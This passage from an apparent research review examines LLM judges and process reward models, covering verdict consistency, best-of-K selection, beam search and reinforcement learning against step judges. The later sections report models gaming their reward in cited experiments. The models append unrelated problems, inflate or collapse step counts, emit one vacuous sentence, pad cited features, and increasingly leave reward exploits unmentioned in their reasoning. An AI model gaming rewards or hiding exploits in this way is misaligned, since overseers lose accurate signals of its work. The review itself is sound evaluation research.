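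Judges can also be consistent but inaccurate. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 essay scripts six times at temperature zero. The marks varied, but the model ranked the essays in a similar order each time, and that order barely correlated with the human ranking. *The Stability Trap* (2026) describes judges that checked whether texts had followed instructions. Their verdicts were over 99% stable, but the evidence they gave was less stable. When checking a word limit, they might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another and still reach the same verdict. A stable verdict is therefore weak evidence that the check the judge wrote out is sound.

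### Why overall scores stay steady

A fifth of the outcomes changed between Yorke's runs, but the overall score hardly changed (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100) because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, a net change of seven.

Chance alone would produce a net change of about this size. If each of the 105 changes were equally likely to go either way, the net change would typically be around √105 ≈ 10 prompts, or 2% of the 500. It grows only with the square root of the number of changes, so a larger benchmark has a steadier score even if the judge is no more consistent on individual prompts.

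Rankings are steadiest when the models being compared are far apart. In all ten of Ayyagari's runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same model came first, and the same models made up the top three and the top five. Two closely matched models in the middle of the table swapped places in four of those runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the models in the top three differed in at least half of the pairs of runs.

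Only random changes cancel in this way. If a judge accepts a certain kind of wrong step in 98% of runs, those errors all raise the score, so the average over thousands of steps is steady but too high. A steady average is also little help to a developer who uses each verdict separately, for instance to label a step for training.

### Order, wording and the choice of judge

The evidence on order effects is mixed. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 questions, but it had also written those answers, so self-preference may explain part of the result. When Ayyagari swapped the order of answers by a stronger and a weaker model, the same model won overall in both orders and the judges' flip rates hardly changed. Order might matter more when the answers are nearly equal in quality.

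*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions that mean the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" To separate the effect of wording from random variation, it also gave the judges each instruction a second time, unchanged. The effect of rewording is the drop from a judge's agreement with itself on the identical prompt to its agreement across the two wordings.

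Among the judges consistent enough to measure, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points on whether statements were true, the task most like step checking. The average drop was 18.1 points for rating the coherence of summaries from one to five. Much of that larger drop came from the five-point scale, because merging the ratings into high and low reduced it to 7.4 points. On the two tasks that involved choosing between texts, agreement fell by 3.4 and 4.5 points. The team had set two points as the smallest effect of practical interest, and after allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, it could not establish that these two drops exceeded that threshold.

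A judge can give almost perfectly consistent verdicts when a prompt is repeated, yet change them when the prompt is reworded. When judging whether statements were true, Llama 3 8B gave the same verdict in 99.8% of identical repeats but in only 88.4% of cases across wordings. Rerunning one prompt would not have revealed this. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't detect consistent errors, since a judge that is wrong in the same way under both wordings gets a perfect score.

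Replacing the judge changes more verdicts than rerunning it. When Yorke used Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4.1, 38.3% of outcomes changed, about twice as many as in a rerun of GPT-4.1, while the overall score moved by only 0.18 points. Yagubyan took the majority verdict of each of two OpenAI models, which removes most of the random variation, and the two agreed on 22 of 29 questions. Such disagreement can be useful in a panel if it means the judges make different mistakes.

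### Evidence from step checking

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, tested prompted reasoning models on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Changing a few words in the instruction shifted the F1 score by up to 3–4 points. The share of individual verdicts that changed could well be larger, because verdicts that become right partly offset verdicts that become wrong in the F1 score.

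Many runs produced no usable verdict. Some judges tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, and some gave their verdict in the wrong format. Others repeated themselves or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit. For one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks were typically shorter than 3,000 tokens, while the lengths of inaccurate ones peaked sharply between 7,000 and 8,000. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models on 1,000 written checks whose verdicts matched human labels, and unusable verdicts became rarer in all but one model.

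A developer has to decide how to count a missing verdict. Counting it as a rejection lowers TPR, and counting it as an acceptance lowers TNR. Requiring a fixed response format can avoid the problem. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses had no readable verdict, and a fixed format brought this close to zero.

Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, asked whether disagreement between runs warns of a wrong verdict. They took 1,152 steps from PRM800K, 11% of which contain an error. Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct judged each step once at a low temperature, which gave the verdict to be tested, and ten more times at a temperature of 1.0. From those ten checks the team estimated q, the judge's probability that the step contains an error, and computed the entropy

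H = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

The entropy H is zero when the judge is certain either way and highest when q is 0.5. A randomly chosen wrong verdict had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for an uninformative measure. Disagreement between runs can therefore help identify steps to recheck, but the judge is also confident in many of its errors.

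*Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification* (2025) has the judge re-examine its own verdict over several rounds and accepts the verdict only once it stops changing. With the strictest stability requirement, the ProcessBench F1 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B rose from 48.9 to 67.2. The rounds are not independent runs, and they also give the judge more time to find mistakes, so the gain cannot be attributed to stability alone.

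Some step judges make the same kind of error consistently. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested three open models on worked solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Some valid solutions took the usual route, and others took an unusual one, for example by first doubling both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10. A program confirmed that every step in both kinds was valid. The judges rejected 2% to 8% of the usual solutions and 76% to 85% of the unusual ones.

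When Mazdarani and Toxtli sampled seven verdicts per solution and took the majority, the judges still rejected 81% to 88% of the unusual valid solutions, so the correctness probability p was probably below one half on most of them. This result calls for caution because the judges also had to name the first wrong step, and for 80% to 99% of the same solutions the majority answer was that there was none. Whether a solution passed therefore depended on which of these two equivalent questions was used.

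### When one rejected step rejects the trace

Random errors matter more if a developer keeps a trace only when the judge accepts every step. Suppose the judge accepts each correct step with probability a, independently of the others. A flawless trace of n steps then passes with probability aⁿ. The solutions in the sample used by Ye and colleagues have 7.7 steps on average, so take n = 8 and a = 0.95:

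0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

This judge accepts 95% of correct steps but discards a third of the flawless traces. With 20 steps per trace, it would discard 64% of them. Its verdict on a trace is also much less repeatable than its verdict on a step. If its errors are random from run to run, two runs will disagree on a correct step 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time and on a flawless trace 2 × 0.66 × 0.34 ≈ 45% of the time.

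The false rejections do not make the surviving traces any better. Suppose an eight-step trace has one wrong step, and the judge accepts that step 40% of the time. The trace passes with probability 0.95⁷ × 0.4 ≈ 0.28, while a flawless trace passes with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, making it about 2.4 times as likely to pass. If the judge never rejected a correct step, the ratio would be 1/0.4 = 2.5. The false rejections therefore remove a third of the flawless traces and slightly increase the proportion of flawed traces among those that pass.

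Ye and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, which has a similar weakness. If seven steps score 0.98 each and the eighth step's score varies between 0.9 and 0.5 from run to run, the product varies between 0.78 and 0.43.

Real judges may discard fewer good traces than this calculation suggests, because their errors are spread unevenly. On Hard2Verify, where solutions average about nine steps, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97.5% of the correct steps. If its errors were independent, 0.975⁹ ≈ 80% of the flawless solutions would pass, or about 33 of the 42. But 41 passed. Most of the correct steps it rejected were probably in solutions that also contained a real error, so rejecting them did not change the verdict on the solution. The flawless solutions may also have been shorter or simpler than average.

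## Why can a judge that agrees with experts on average still pick the wrong solution?

A judge's agreement with experts is averaged over many outputs, but best-of-K selection picks only the solution that the judge scores highest among K solutions to one problem. The judge tends to overrate that solution. Much of a judge's average agreement can also come from telling easy problems from hard ones, which does not help it choose between two solutions to the same problem. Most of the measurements below come from judges and reward models that score whole answers, and there is less evidence on selecting individual steps.

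### Why the winner is overrated

The earlier example of regressional Goodhart also applies to whole solutions, with each solution's score M equal to its true quality G plus the judge's error ε. If all K solutions were equally good, the judge would pick whichever one it overrated most.

As before, let G and ε be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, and the expected top score among K solutions is √2·m_K, where m_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning score:

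E[G of the winner] = E[ε of the winner] = m_K/√2.

For K = 16, m_K is about 1.77. The winner scores 2.50 on average, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. The best of the 16 solutions has an average quality of 1.77.

| Candidates (K) | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Best quality available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
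| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As K grows, the winner gets better but falls further behind the best solution available. This judge needs about 100 candidates to match what a perfect judge would get from 16. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) notes that the chance of passing over the best candidate grows with K, and reports that weaker evaluators such as PRMs become increasingly vulnerable to this at 16 to 64 candidates. The gains also slow, because m_K never exceeds √(2 ln K), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-K selection.

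If quality and error have different spreads, the winner's expected quality is r·m_K, where r is the correlation between score and quality among solutions to the same problem. A perfect judge would achieve m_K, so the judge achieves a fraction r of the possible improvement. In the table, r is about 0.71.

A judge that only accepts or rejects solutions reaches a ceiling sooner, because it cannot rank the ones it accepts. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the accuracy of best-of-K selection for this case. If q is the probability that the judge accepts a solution, then

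accuracy = [1 − (1 − q)^K]·precision + (1 − q)^K·(share of rejected solutions that are correct).

As the number of candidates, K, grows, the judge becomes almost certain to accept at least one solution, and accuracy approaches the judge's precision. Suppose a developer draws solutions at random from a pool like Hard2Verify's, in which 21% are flawless, and selects among them using Claude Sonnet 4's whole-solution verdicts, which accept 53% of the pool. With four candidates, the selected solution is flawless 37% of the time, and adding more candidates can't raise this above the judge's precision of 39%. Accuracy would probably be lower with real candidates, since solutions to the same problem often share a mistake.

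### When more candidates make the choice worse

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that optimising harder against a learned reward model can raise the score it gives while true quality falls. This cannot happen with the independent normal errors described above, and later work has examined which kinds of error cause it.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same equation with an upper limit on true quality. It shows that when K is very large, the winner's quality depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A very high score needs either high quality or a large error. If errors are normally distributed, each additional unit of error is less likely than the one before, so high quality becomes the more plausible explanation and the winner's quality approaches the maximum. If each additional unit is equally unlikely, as in a Laplace distribution,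 the winner's quality levels off below the maximum. If errors are heavy-tailed, an already huge error could almost as easily be a little larger, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. In this case, the winner's quality first rises with K and then falls back to that of a randomly chosen solution.

Selection can do worse than random choice if the judge's errors are largest on poor solutions, because the most extreme scores then belong to poor solutions. This can happen even if the errors are normally distributed and average zero. In one simulated setting where quality eventually fell, the judge still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so an overall measure of how well it orders outputs would not have revealed the problem. Selection uses only the top of the score distribution. With 64 candidates, the selected solution comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so a fault confined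 to that 1% can make about half of the judge's choices wrong while barely changing its average accuracy.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose correct answers' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. With four of each, the best correct answer scores 2.03 on average and the best wrong one 1.54. With 50 of each, the best wrong answer scores higher on average, at 3.37 compared with 3.25 for the best correct one. As the number of candidates grows, the result depends more on the spread of the scores and less on their averages.

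For normal scores, Yano and colleagues estimate the number of candidates at which wrong answers catch up as

K* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. This is a rough approximation. It gives about 7 for the example, although with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers the expected top scores actually meet at a little over 50 candidates in total. It does show how sensitive the turning point is to the spreads. Lowering the standard deviation of the wrong answers from 1.5 to 1.25 raises K* from 7 to about 3,000.

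The two teams' evidence from real reward models differs somewhat on how often picking the top-scoring answer backfires. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with an answering model, mostly in mathematics and code. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The team takes this as a sign that selection may often backfire. Gui and colleagues tested selection directly with 13 reward models on five tasks, using up to 32 candidate answers. The top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all on one programming benchmark. For one of these six reward models, accuracy was highest with two candidates and about six percentage points lower with 32.

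These findings are compatible, because a greater spread among wrong answers predicts a decline at some K, which may be far above 32. Rank accuracy was also almost as good as a measure designed for the top scores at predicting where limiting the number of candidates would help. So in practice, a judge that ranks well overall seldom seems to fail badly among the top scores, at least for moderate K. Both studies keep the answering model fixed, so they do not cover training against a judge.

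### Agreement across prompts and within one prompt

The correlation r in the formula above is calculated across solutions to the same problem, but developers often report the correlation across all outputs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured both on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, each with a reference score for quality. GPT-5 rated every answer from 0 to 100 at temperature zero, and Landesberg selected the highest-rated answer to each prompt.

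GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best of four answers for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice. Its *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that it achieved, was 21%.

The overall correlation is higher because it also rewards the judge for knowing which prompts tend to get good answers. Differences between prompts make up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's ratings. The overall correlation is therefore roughly

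√(0.74 × 0.81)·r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19)·r_within,

where r_between is the correlation between the prompts' average scores. With r_within = 0.27, the second term contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47. Nearly nine tenths of the agreement thus concerns differences between prompts, which are irrelevant to selection. In the extreme case, a judge that gave every answer to a prompt the same score, equal to their true average quality, would have an overall correlation of √0.81 = 0.9. It could not choose between the answers at all.

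Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge recovers a share of the possible improvement close to its within-prompt correlation, as the normal model predicts. But this rule is less dependable for weak judges. In two side tests, judges with a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 recovered only about 2% of the possible improvement.

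A judge can pick the wrong solution partly because it gives competing answers the same rating. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings and gave two answers to the same prompt the same rating 67% of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a matched set of pairs, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the task easier. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair gave lower recovery than rating each answer separately, for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. Adjusting the ratings to match the reference scores on average raised the overall correlation by about 23% but left recovery almost unchanged, because it preserved the order of the answers.

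The gap between the overall and within-problem correlations was smaller for mathematical reasoning than for chat answers. On 512 competition problems with 32 solutions each, with answer correctness as the reference, the overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-problem correlation was 0.30. Only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems, so agreement about which problems were easier, which doesn't help pick a solution, inflated the overall correlation less. Even with this smaller gap, recovery was only 30%.

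The same distinction matters for step benchmarks, which pool steps from many problems to calculate TPR and TNR. A judge that accepted more steps on easy problems, regardless of whether they were correct, would do better than chance on these measures, but it could not tell a good solution from a bad one to the same problem. A developer who wants to use a judge for selection should therefore test it on several solutions to each problem, preferably all by the model that will write the candidates.

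### Selecting at every step

A developer can use a judge to guide a solution while a model is still writing it. In *beam search*, the model proposes several next steps, the judge ranks the resulting partial solutions, and the model continues only the highest-ranked ones.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, compared this approach with ranking complete answers. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers ten open judges with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For beam search, the writing model produced ten partial solutions at a time, the judge kept five, and the model continued each of these in two ways. The team measured *normalised helpfulness*:

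h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy).

Here p_judge is the success rate with the judge, p_greedy is the rate when the model writes one answer at temperature zero, and p_oracle is the rate with perfect selection. A negative h means the developer would have done better without the judge.

| | Ranking complete answers | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 0.177 | 0.138 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 (scores whole answers) | 0.195 (PRM) |
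| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

The best judge, with 70 billion parameters, beat the reward models at ranking complete answers but lost to a 7-billion-parameter PRM in beam search. The two results are not directly comparable, because the ranking test also includes instruction-following tasks, on which judges did best. None of the judges had been designed to assess unfinished answers, and all are now old. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that training on partial solutions helps than that prompted judges have a lasting weakness.

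PRMs also work poorly with beam search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested the same PRM on 23 sets of mathematical problems. Beam search was 71.9% accurate, against 72.7% when the PRM chose among eight complete solutions. The difference was not statistically significant, but beam search generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the PRM sometimes failed to pick a correct solution that was available. When the search kept only the best partial solution at each step, raising the number of proposals from 6 to 20 did not improve accuracy.

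One reason is that the PRM's scores are less informative early in a solution. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps before the end. Beam search has to make its first choices using the weaker early scores, whereas selection among complete solutions can use the later ones.

Early mistakes are also hard to undo. If a judge picks a bad complete solution, a second check could still find the good one in the pool, but beam search never completes a good partial solution that the judge drops. Suppose the search keeps one partial solution at a time, and at each step there is a 3% chance that the judge replaces a promising one with one that cannot succeed. The probability that the search is still on a promising path after 20 steps is 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%.

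Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, model this process by treating a PRM's score as the true value plus systematic bias and random noise, both of which can be largest early on. If the search keeps only one partial solution, a single overrated one can derail it. Keeping several helps because more errors must coincide to derail the search. But similar partial solutions may share the same bias, so Joo and Klabjan balance high scores against variety when choosing which to keep. Their method improved on ordinary PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average.

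The loss of variety may also explain a result in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Guided search beat independent sampling when both produced few solutions, but lost when both produced many. It lost by more on harder problems and on problems unlike those in the training data.

Results from agent tasks are more encouraging. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to choose each of an agent's actions, such as a command or a tool call. As the number of candidate actions per step increased from one to nine, the success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

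An ordinary judge gives its single most likely rating, such as 4 out of 5, which can produce ties. To address this, Kwok and colleagues average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. In one example, a judge with a five-point scale rated a correct and an incorrect attempt equally in 88 of 100 runs. With averaged ratings on a 20-point scale, there were no ties, and the correct attempt scored higher in 77 runs and lower in 23. The finer scores revealed a real preference for the correct attempt, but not a reliable one. The team also averaged repeated evaluations to reduce random error.

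Several differences could explain why selection at every step worked here. The judge produced finer scores than the judges in JETTS, there were few candidates, and agents receive feedback from their environment. If a command fails, the agent usually sees an error message and can try something else, whereas a mathematical solution gives no such signal when an early lemma is false. The success rates measure whether the agent completed its task, so they do not show that the judge identified correct steps.

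Kwok and colleagues also used the method to choose among five complete attempts by GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench. Success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect selection would have reached 92.1%. By Landesberg's measure, the method recovered 38% of the possible gain. The experiment on individual actions used a different model and set-up, so the results do not show whether choosing among actions or complete attempts works better for the same cost.

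## What do models learn when they are trained to please a step judge?

Models trained on a step judge's verdicts can learn to reason better, but they also learn anything else that earns a high score. In published training runs, models have split simple calculations into needless steps, added easy problems to their answers and stopped solving problems altogether, all while the judge's score rose. The damage depends on how the developer turns verdicts into a reward and on whether the judge tends to overrate or underrate the model's work.

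### From verdicts to rewards

In reinforcement learning with a step judge, a model writes several solutions to each problem and the judge's verdicts determine their rewards. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative, which compares each solution with the others in its group. If solution i earns the reward r_i, its *advantage* is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

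Suppose the judge accepts 4 of 16 solutions, and accepted solutions earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so an accepted solution has an advantage of 1.73 and a rejected one −0.58. Training makes the accepted solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. As in best-of-K selection, only differences in reward between solutions to the same problem matter, so the model learns nothing if all 16 earn the same reward.

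For their training runs, Rahman and colleagues used a generative PRM with 14 billion parameters, which had learned from labels produced by a vote. It explains its verdict on each step and ends by stating whether the answer is correct. They first taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, to put each step in its own tag, then trained it on 17,000 problems without using the known answers. They tried four ways of turning the PRM's verdicts into a training signal:

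- **Final verdict.** The reward is y, which is 1 if the PRM concludes that the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- **Step fraction.** The reward is 0.4·k/n + 0.6·y, where the PRM accepts k of the n steps.
- **Selective advantage.** The final verdict sets the advantage, but it applies only to steps whose own verdict agrees with it. These are accepted steps in above-average solutions and rejected steps in below-average ones.
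- **Global step reward.** Each accepted step earns 1/n and each rejected step −1/n. These step rewards make up 20% of the training signal, and the final verdict makes up the rest.

### Three exploits

The first exploit, *solution appending*, appeared when the team used the final verdict without any rules about format. The model attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. One problem asked how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer is 204, but the model answered 2.5, a walking speed, and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The PRM gave this response the full reward of 1.0.

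Within 50 to 100 training steps, the average reward reached its maximum and accuracy on competition problems fell almost to zero. A judge that gave only a final verdict, without checking the steps, seemed to work until about training step 400, then also failed. A benchmark of ordinary solutions would probably not have revealed this weakness, because models rarely append a second problem unless training rewards it.

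The second exploit, *step inflation*, follows from the step-fraction formula. Suppose a solution has five steps, the PRM rejects one of them, and it also rejects the answer, so y = 0. The reward is

0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32.

If the model splits the same reasoning into 25 steps, of which the PRM still rejects one, the reward becomes

0.4 × 24/25 = 0.384.

A longer solution can gain 0.064 in reward without better reasoning, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small gain. Suppose all 16 solutions to a problem fail in this way, half with five steps and half with 25. The mean reward is 0.352 and the standard deviation 0.032, so the short solutions have an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1. Training then pushes the model towards longer solutions as strongly as it would push it towards correct ones if half of the group had been right.

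The PRM makes no mistake in this example, so a more accurate judge would not remove the incentive. The incentive comes from the formula, which uses the fraction of accepted steps as a measure of quality.

Rahman and colleagues saw the number of reasoning steps rise throughout training with this reward. At training step 80, the model solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. By training step 270, it took 39 steps to solve the same problem, and used the first to state that it needed to understand the problem and the notation. Both solutions reached the right answer, but the longer one mistakenly listed 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and discarded it two steps later.

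Selective advantage also produced longer and longer solutions when the team did not penalise the number of steps. The PRM found few of the errors in long solutions, so it accepted nearly every step and the selection had little effect.

The third exploit, *step reduction*, is the opposite. Under the global step reward, ten accepted steps earn 0.1 each, but a single accepted step earns 1. Without a penalty, the model put its entire solution into one step tag. The PRM still divided the text into several steps, but it usually accepted the first, which was enough to earn a positive reward. The same PRM thus led to very long or very short lists of steps, depending on the reward formula.

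### Why constrained rewards beat answer checking

To stop solution appending, the team gave a reward of zero unless the response had exactly one answer tag and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. These rules did not stop step inflation, because a solution with 39 small steps satisfies them. The final-verdict reward does not count steps, so it gives the model no incentive to add them.

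With the format rules and the final-verdict reward, the trained model averaged 47.4% on six sets of math problems. The same model averaged 34.5% before reinforcement learning, and 43.9% when the reward came from checking its answers against the known ones. The PRM-trained model did better on all six sets. Its lead on two of them was a single problem out of 30, but the lead held when the team averaged 16 attempts at each problem.

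One likely reason a fallible judge can beat an exact check of the answer is that the check rewards correct answers reached by luck, while a judge that reads the steps can reject some of them. The quality of the verdicts matters too. A PRM that learned from the same labels but gave its verdicts without explanations brought the average to only 44.1%. The model in training never reads the explanations, so they can help only by changing the verdicts. All of these scores measure final answers, so they do not show that the model's steps became more reliable.

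In this experiment, the step verdicts affected the reward only through the PRM's final conclusion. The team also compared the four formulas on three of the six sets. Selective advantage did best, at 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict. Using step verdicts directly can therefore help, but the step fraction, an obvious way of doing so, did worst of the four.

### When a PRM's score is the only reward

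Other teams have trained models on the numerical scores of discriminative PRMs, with worse results. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one run, the reward came from a Skywork PRM that estimates the chance of success. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

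In a second run, the reward was the lowest score that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave to any step in a solution. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence scored well because it contains no error, and the reward measured only whether steps were valid, not whether they were useful.

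To measure how much of the Skywork PRM's higher score depended on style, the team also reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from the wording. The other 57% survived rewording, but the model's accuracy was too low for this part to reflect much correct mathematics.

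When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions in an earlier test, the scores of a larger PRM from the same Skywork series fell by only 0.02 on average, which suggested that style was not a problem. Training probably led the model to unusual wording that such a test does not cover. However, the training experiment was harsh, because the problems were far too hard for such a small model to have much chance of raising its reward by solving them.

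The labels used to train a PRM also affect how a model exploits it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward hacking could occur both with a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K and with one trained without labels, but it took different forms. In the simplest form, the model gave empty or nonsensical responses that scored highly. This form disappeared when the team kept the standard training method but replaced the human labels with ones generated by the unsupervised PRM.

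Training on written reasoning can also make that reasoning a worse guide to a model's behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the model's solutions showed more signs of exploiting the reward, but its reasoning mentioned this less often. The share of exploits it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

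### Computing the true reward exactly

Comparing a judge's score with final-answer accuracy reveals little about the quality of individual steps. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a task designed so that a program can compute exactly how good a model's stated reasons are.

In this task, a model explains the decisions of a policy gate, a set of rules that allows or blocks actions such as an AI agent's request to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, how the user logged in and whether the message contains credentials. The model sees the request, the rules and the decision, and writes an explanation of two to four sentences. Each explanation cites several reasons, which may be relevant or irrelevant, so judging it is closer to checking steps than grading a whole answer is. However, the explanation is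 not a multi-step reasoning trace.

There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out the decision for all of them. It then scores an explanation as follows:

1. It fixes the values of some features and tries every combination of the others. If the decision never changes, the fixed features are *sufficient* to explain it.
2. It does this for all subsets of the ten features and keeps the sufficient sets from which no feature can be removed. These are the *minimal sufficient reasons*.
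3. It calculates P, the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and R, the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation covers.
4. The true reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

For example, one explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered, so P was 3/8. It covered a complete minimal reason, so R was 1. Its true reward was therefore 2 × 0.375/1.375 ≈ 0.55.

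The team then made seven kinds of imperfect verifier, each of which changes one part of this calculation:

- **Sufficiency** rewards an explanation if the cited features are enough to determine the decision, however many irrelevant ones it adds.
- **Recall only** rewards R and ignores P.
- **Outcome only** checks whether the explanation states the right decision.
- **Noise** randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited.
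- **Coarse categories** treats related features as if they were the same.
- **Outdated policy** uses a version of the rules with one rule missing.
- **LLM judge** uses a language model to identify the cited features.

Before training, the team measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards. A tie counts as half an error. They also measured each verifier's bias, which is how far its score lies above or below the true reward on average. They call a verifier *optimistic* if its bias is positive and *pessimistic* if negative.

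They next trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 150 steps with each verifier, while the exact program scored every output in parallel. The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on 96 requests to gates it had not seen in training. Where the table gives two final values, they ran the experiment twice.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Average bias | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
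| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

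### Four training outcomes

With the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its list of cited features. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so citing nearly everything is a safe way to earn a high score. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations meanwhile became slightly shorter, so a check on length would have missed the problem. The recall-only verifier has the same weakness and produced the same behaviour.

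The outcome-only verifier gave nearly every explanation full marks, because the model could already state the right decision. All the explanations in a group then had the same reward, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. A step judge that accepts almost everything, as the weakest judges on Hard2Verify do, would probably cause the same problem.

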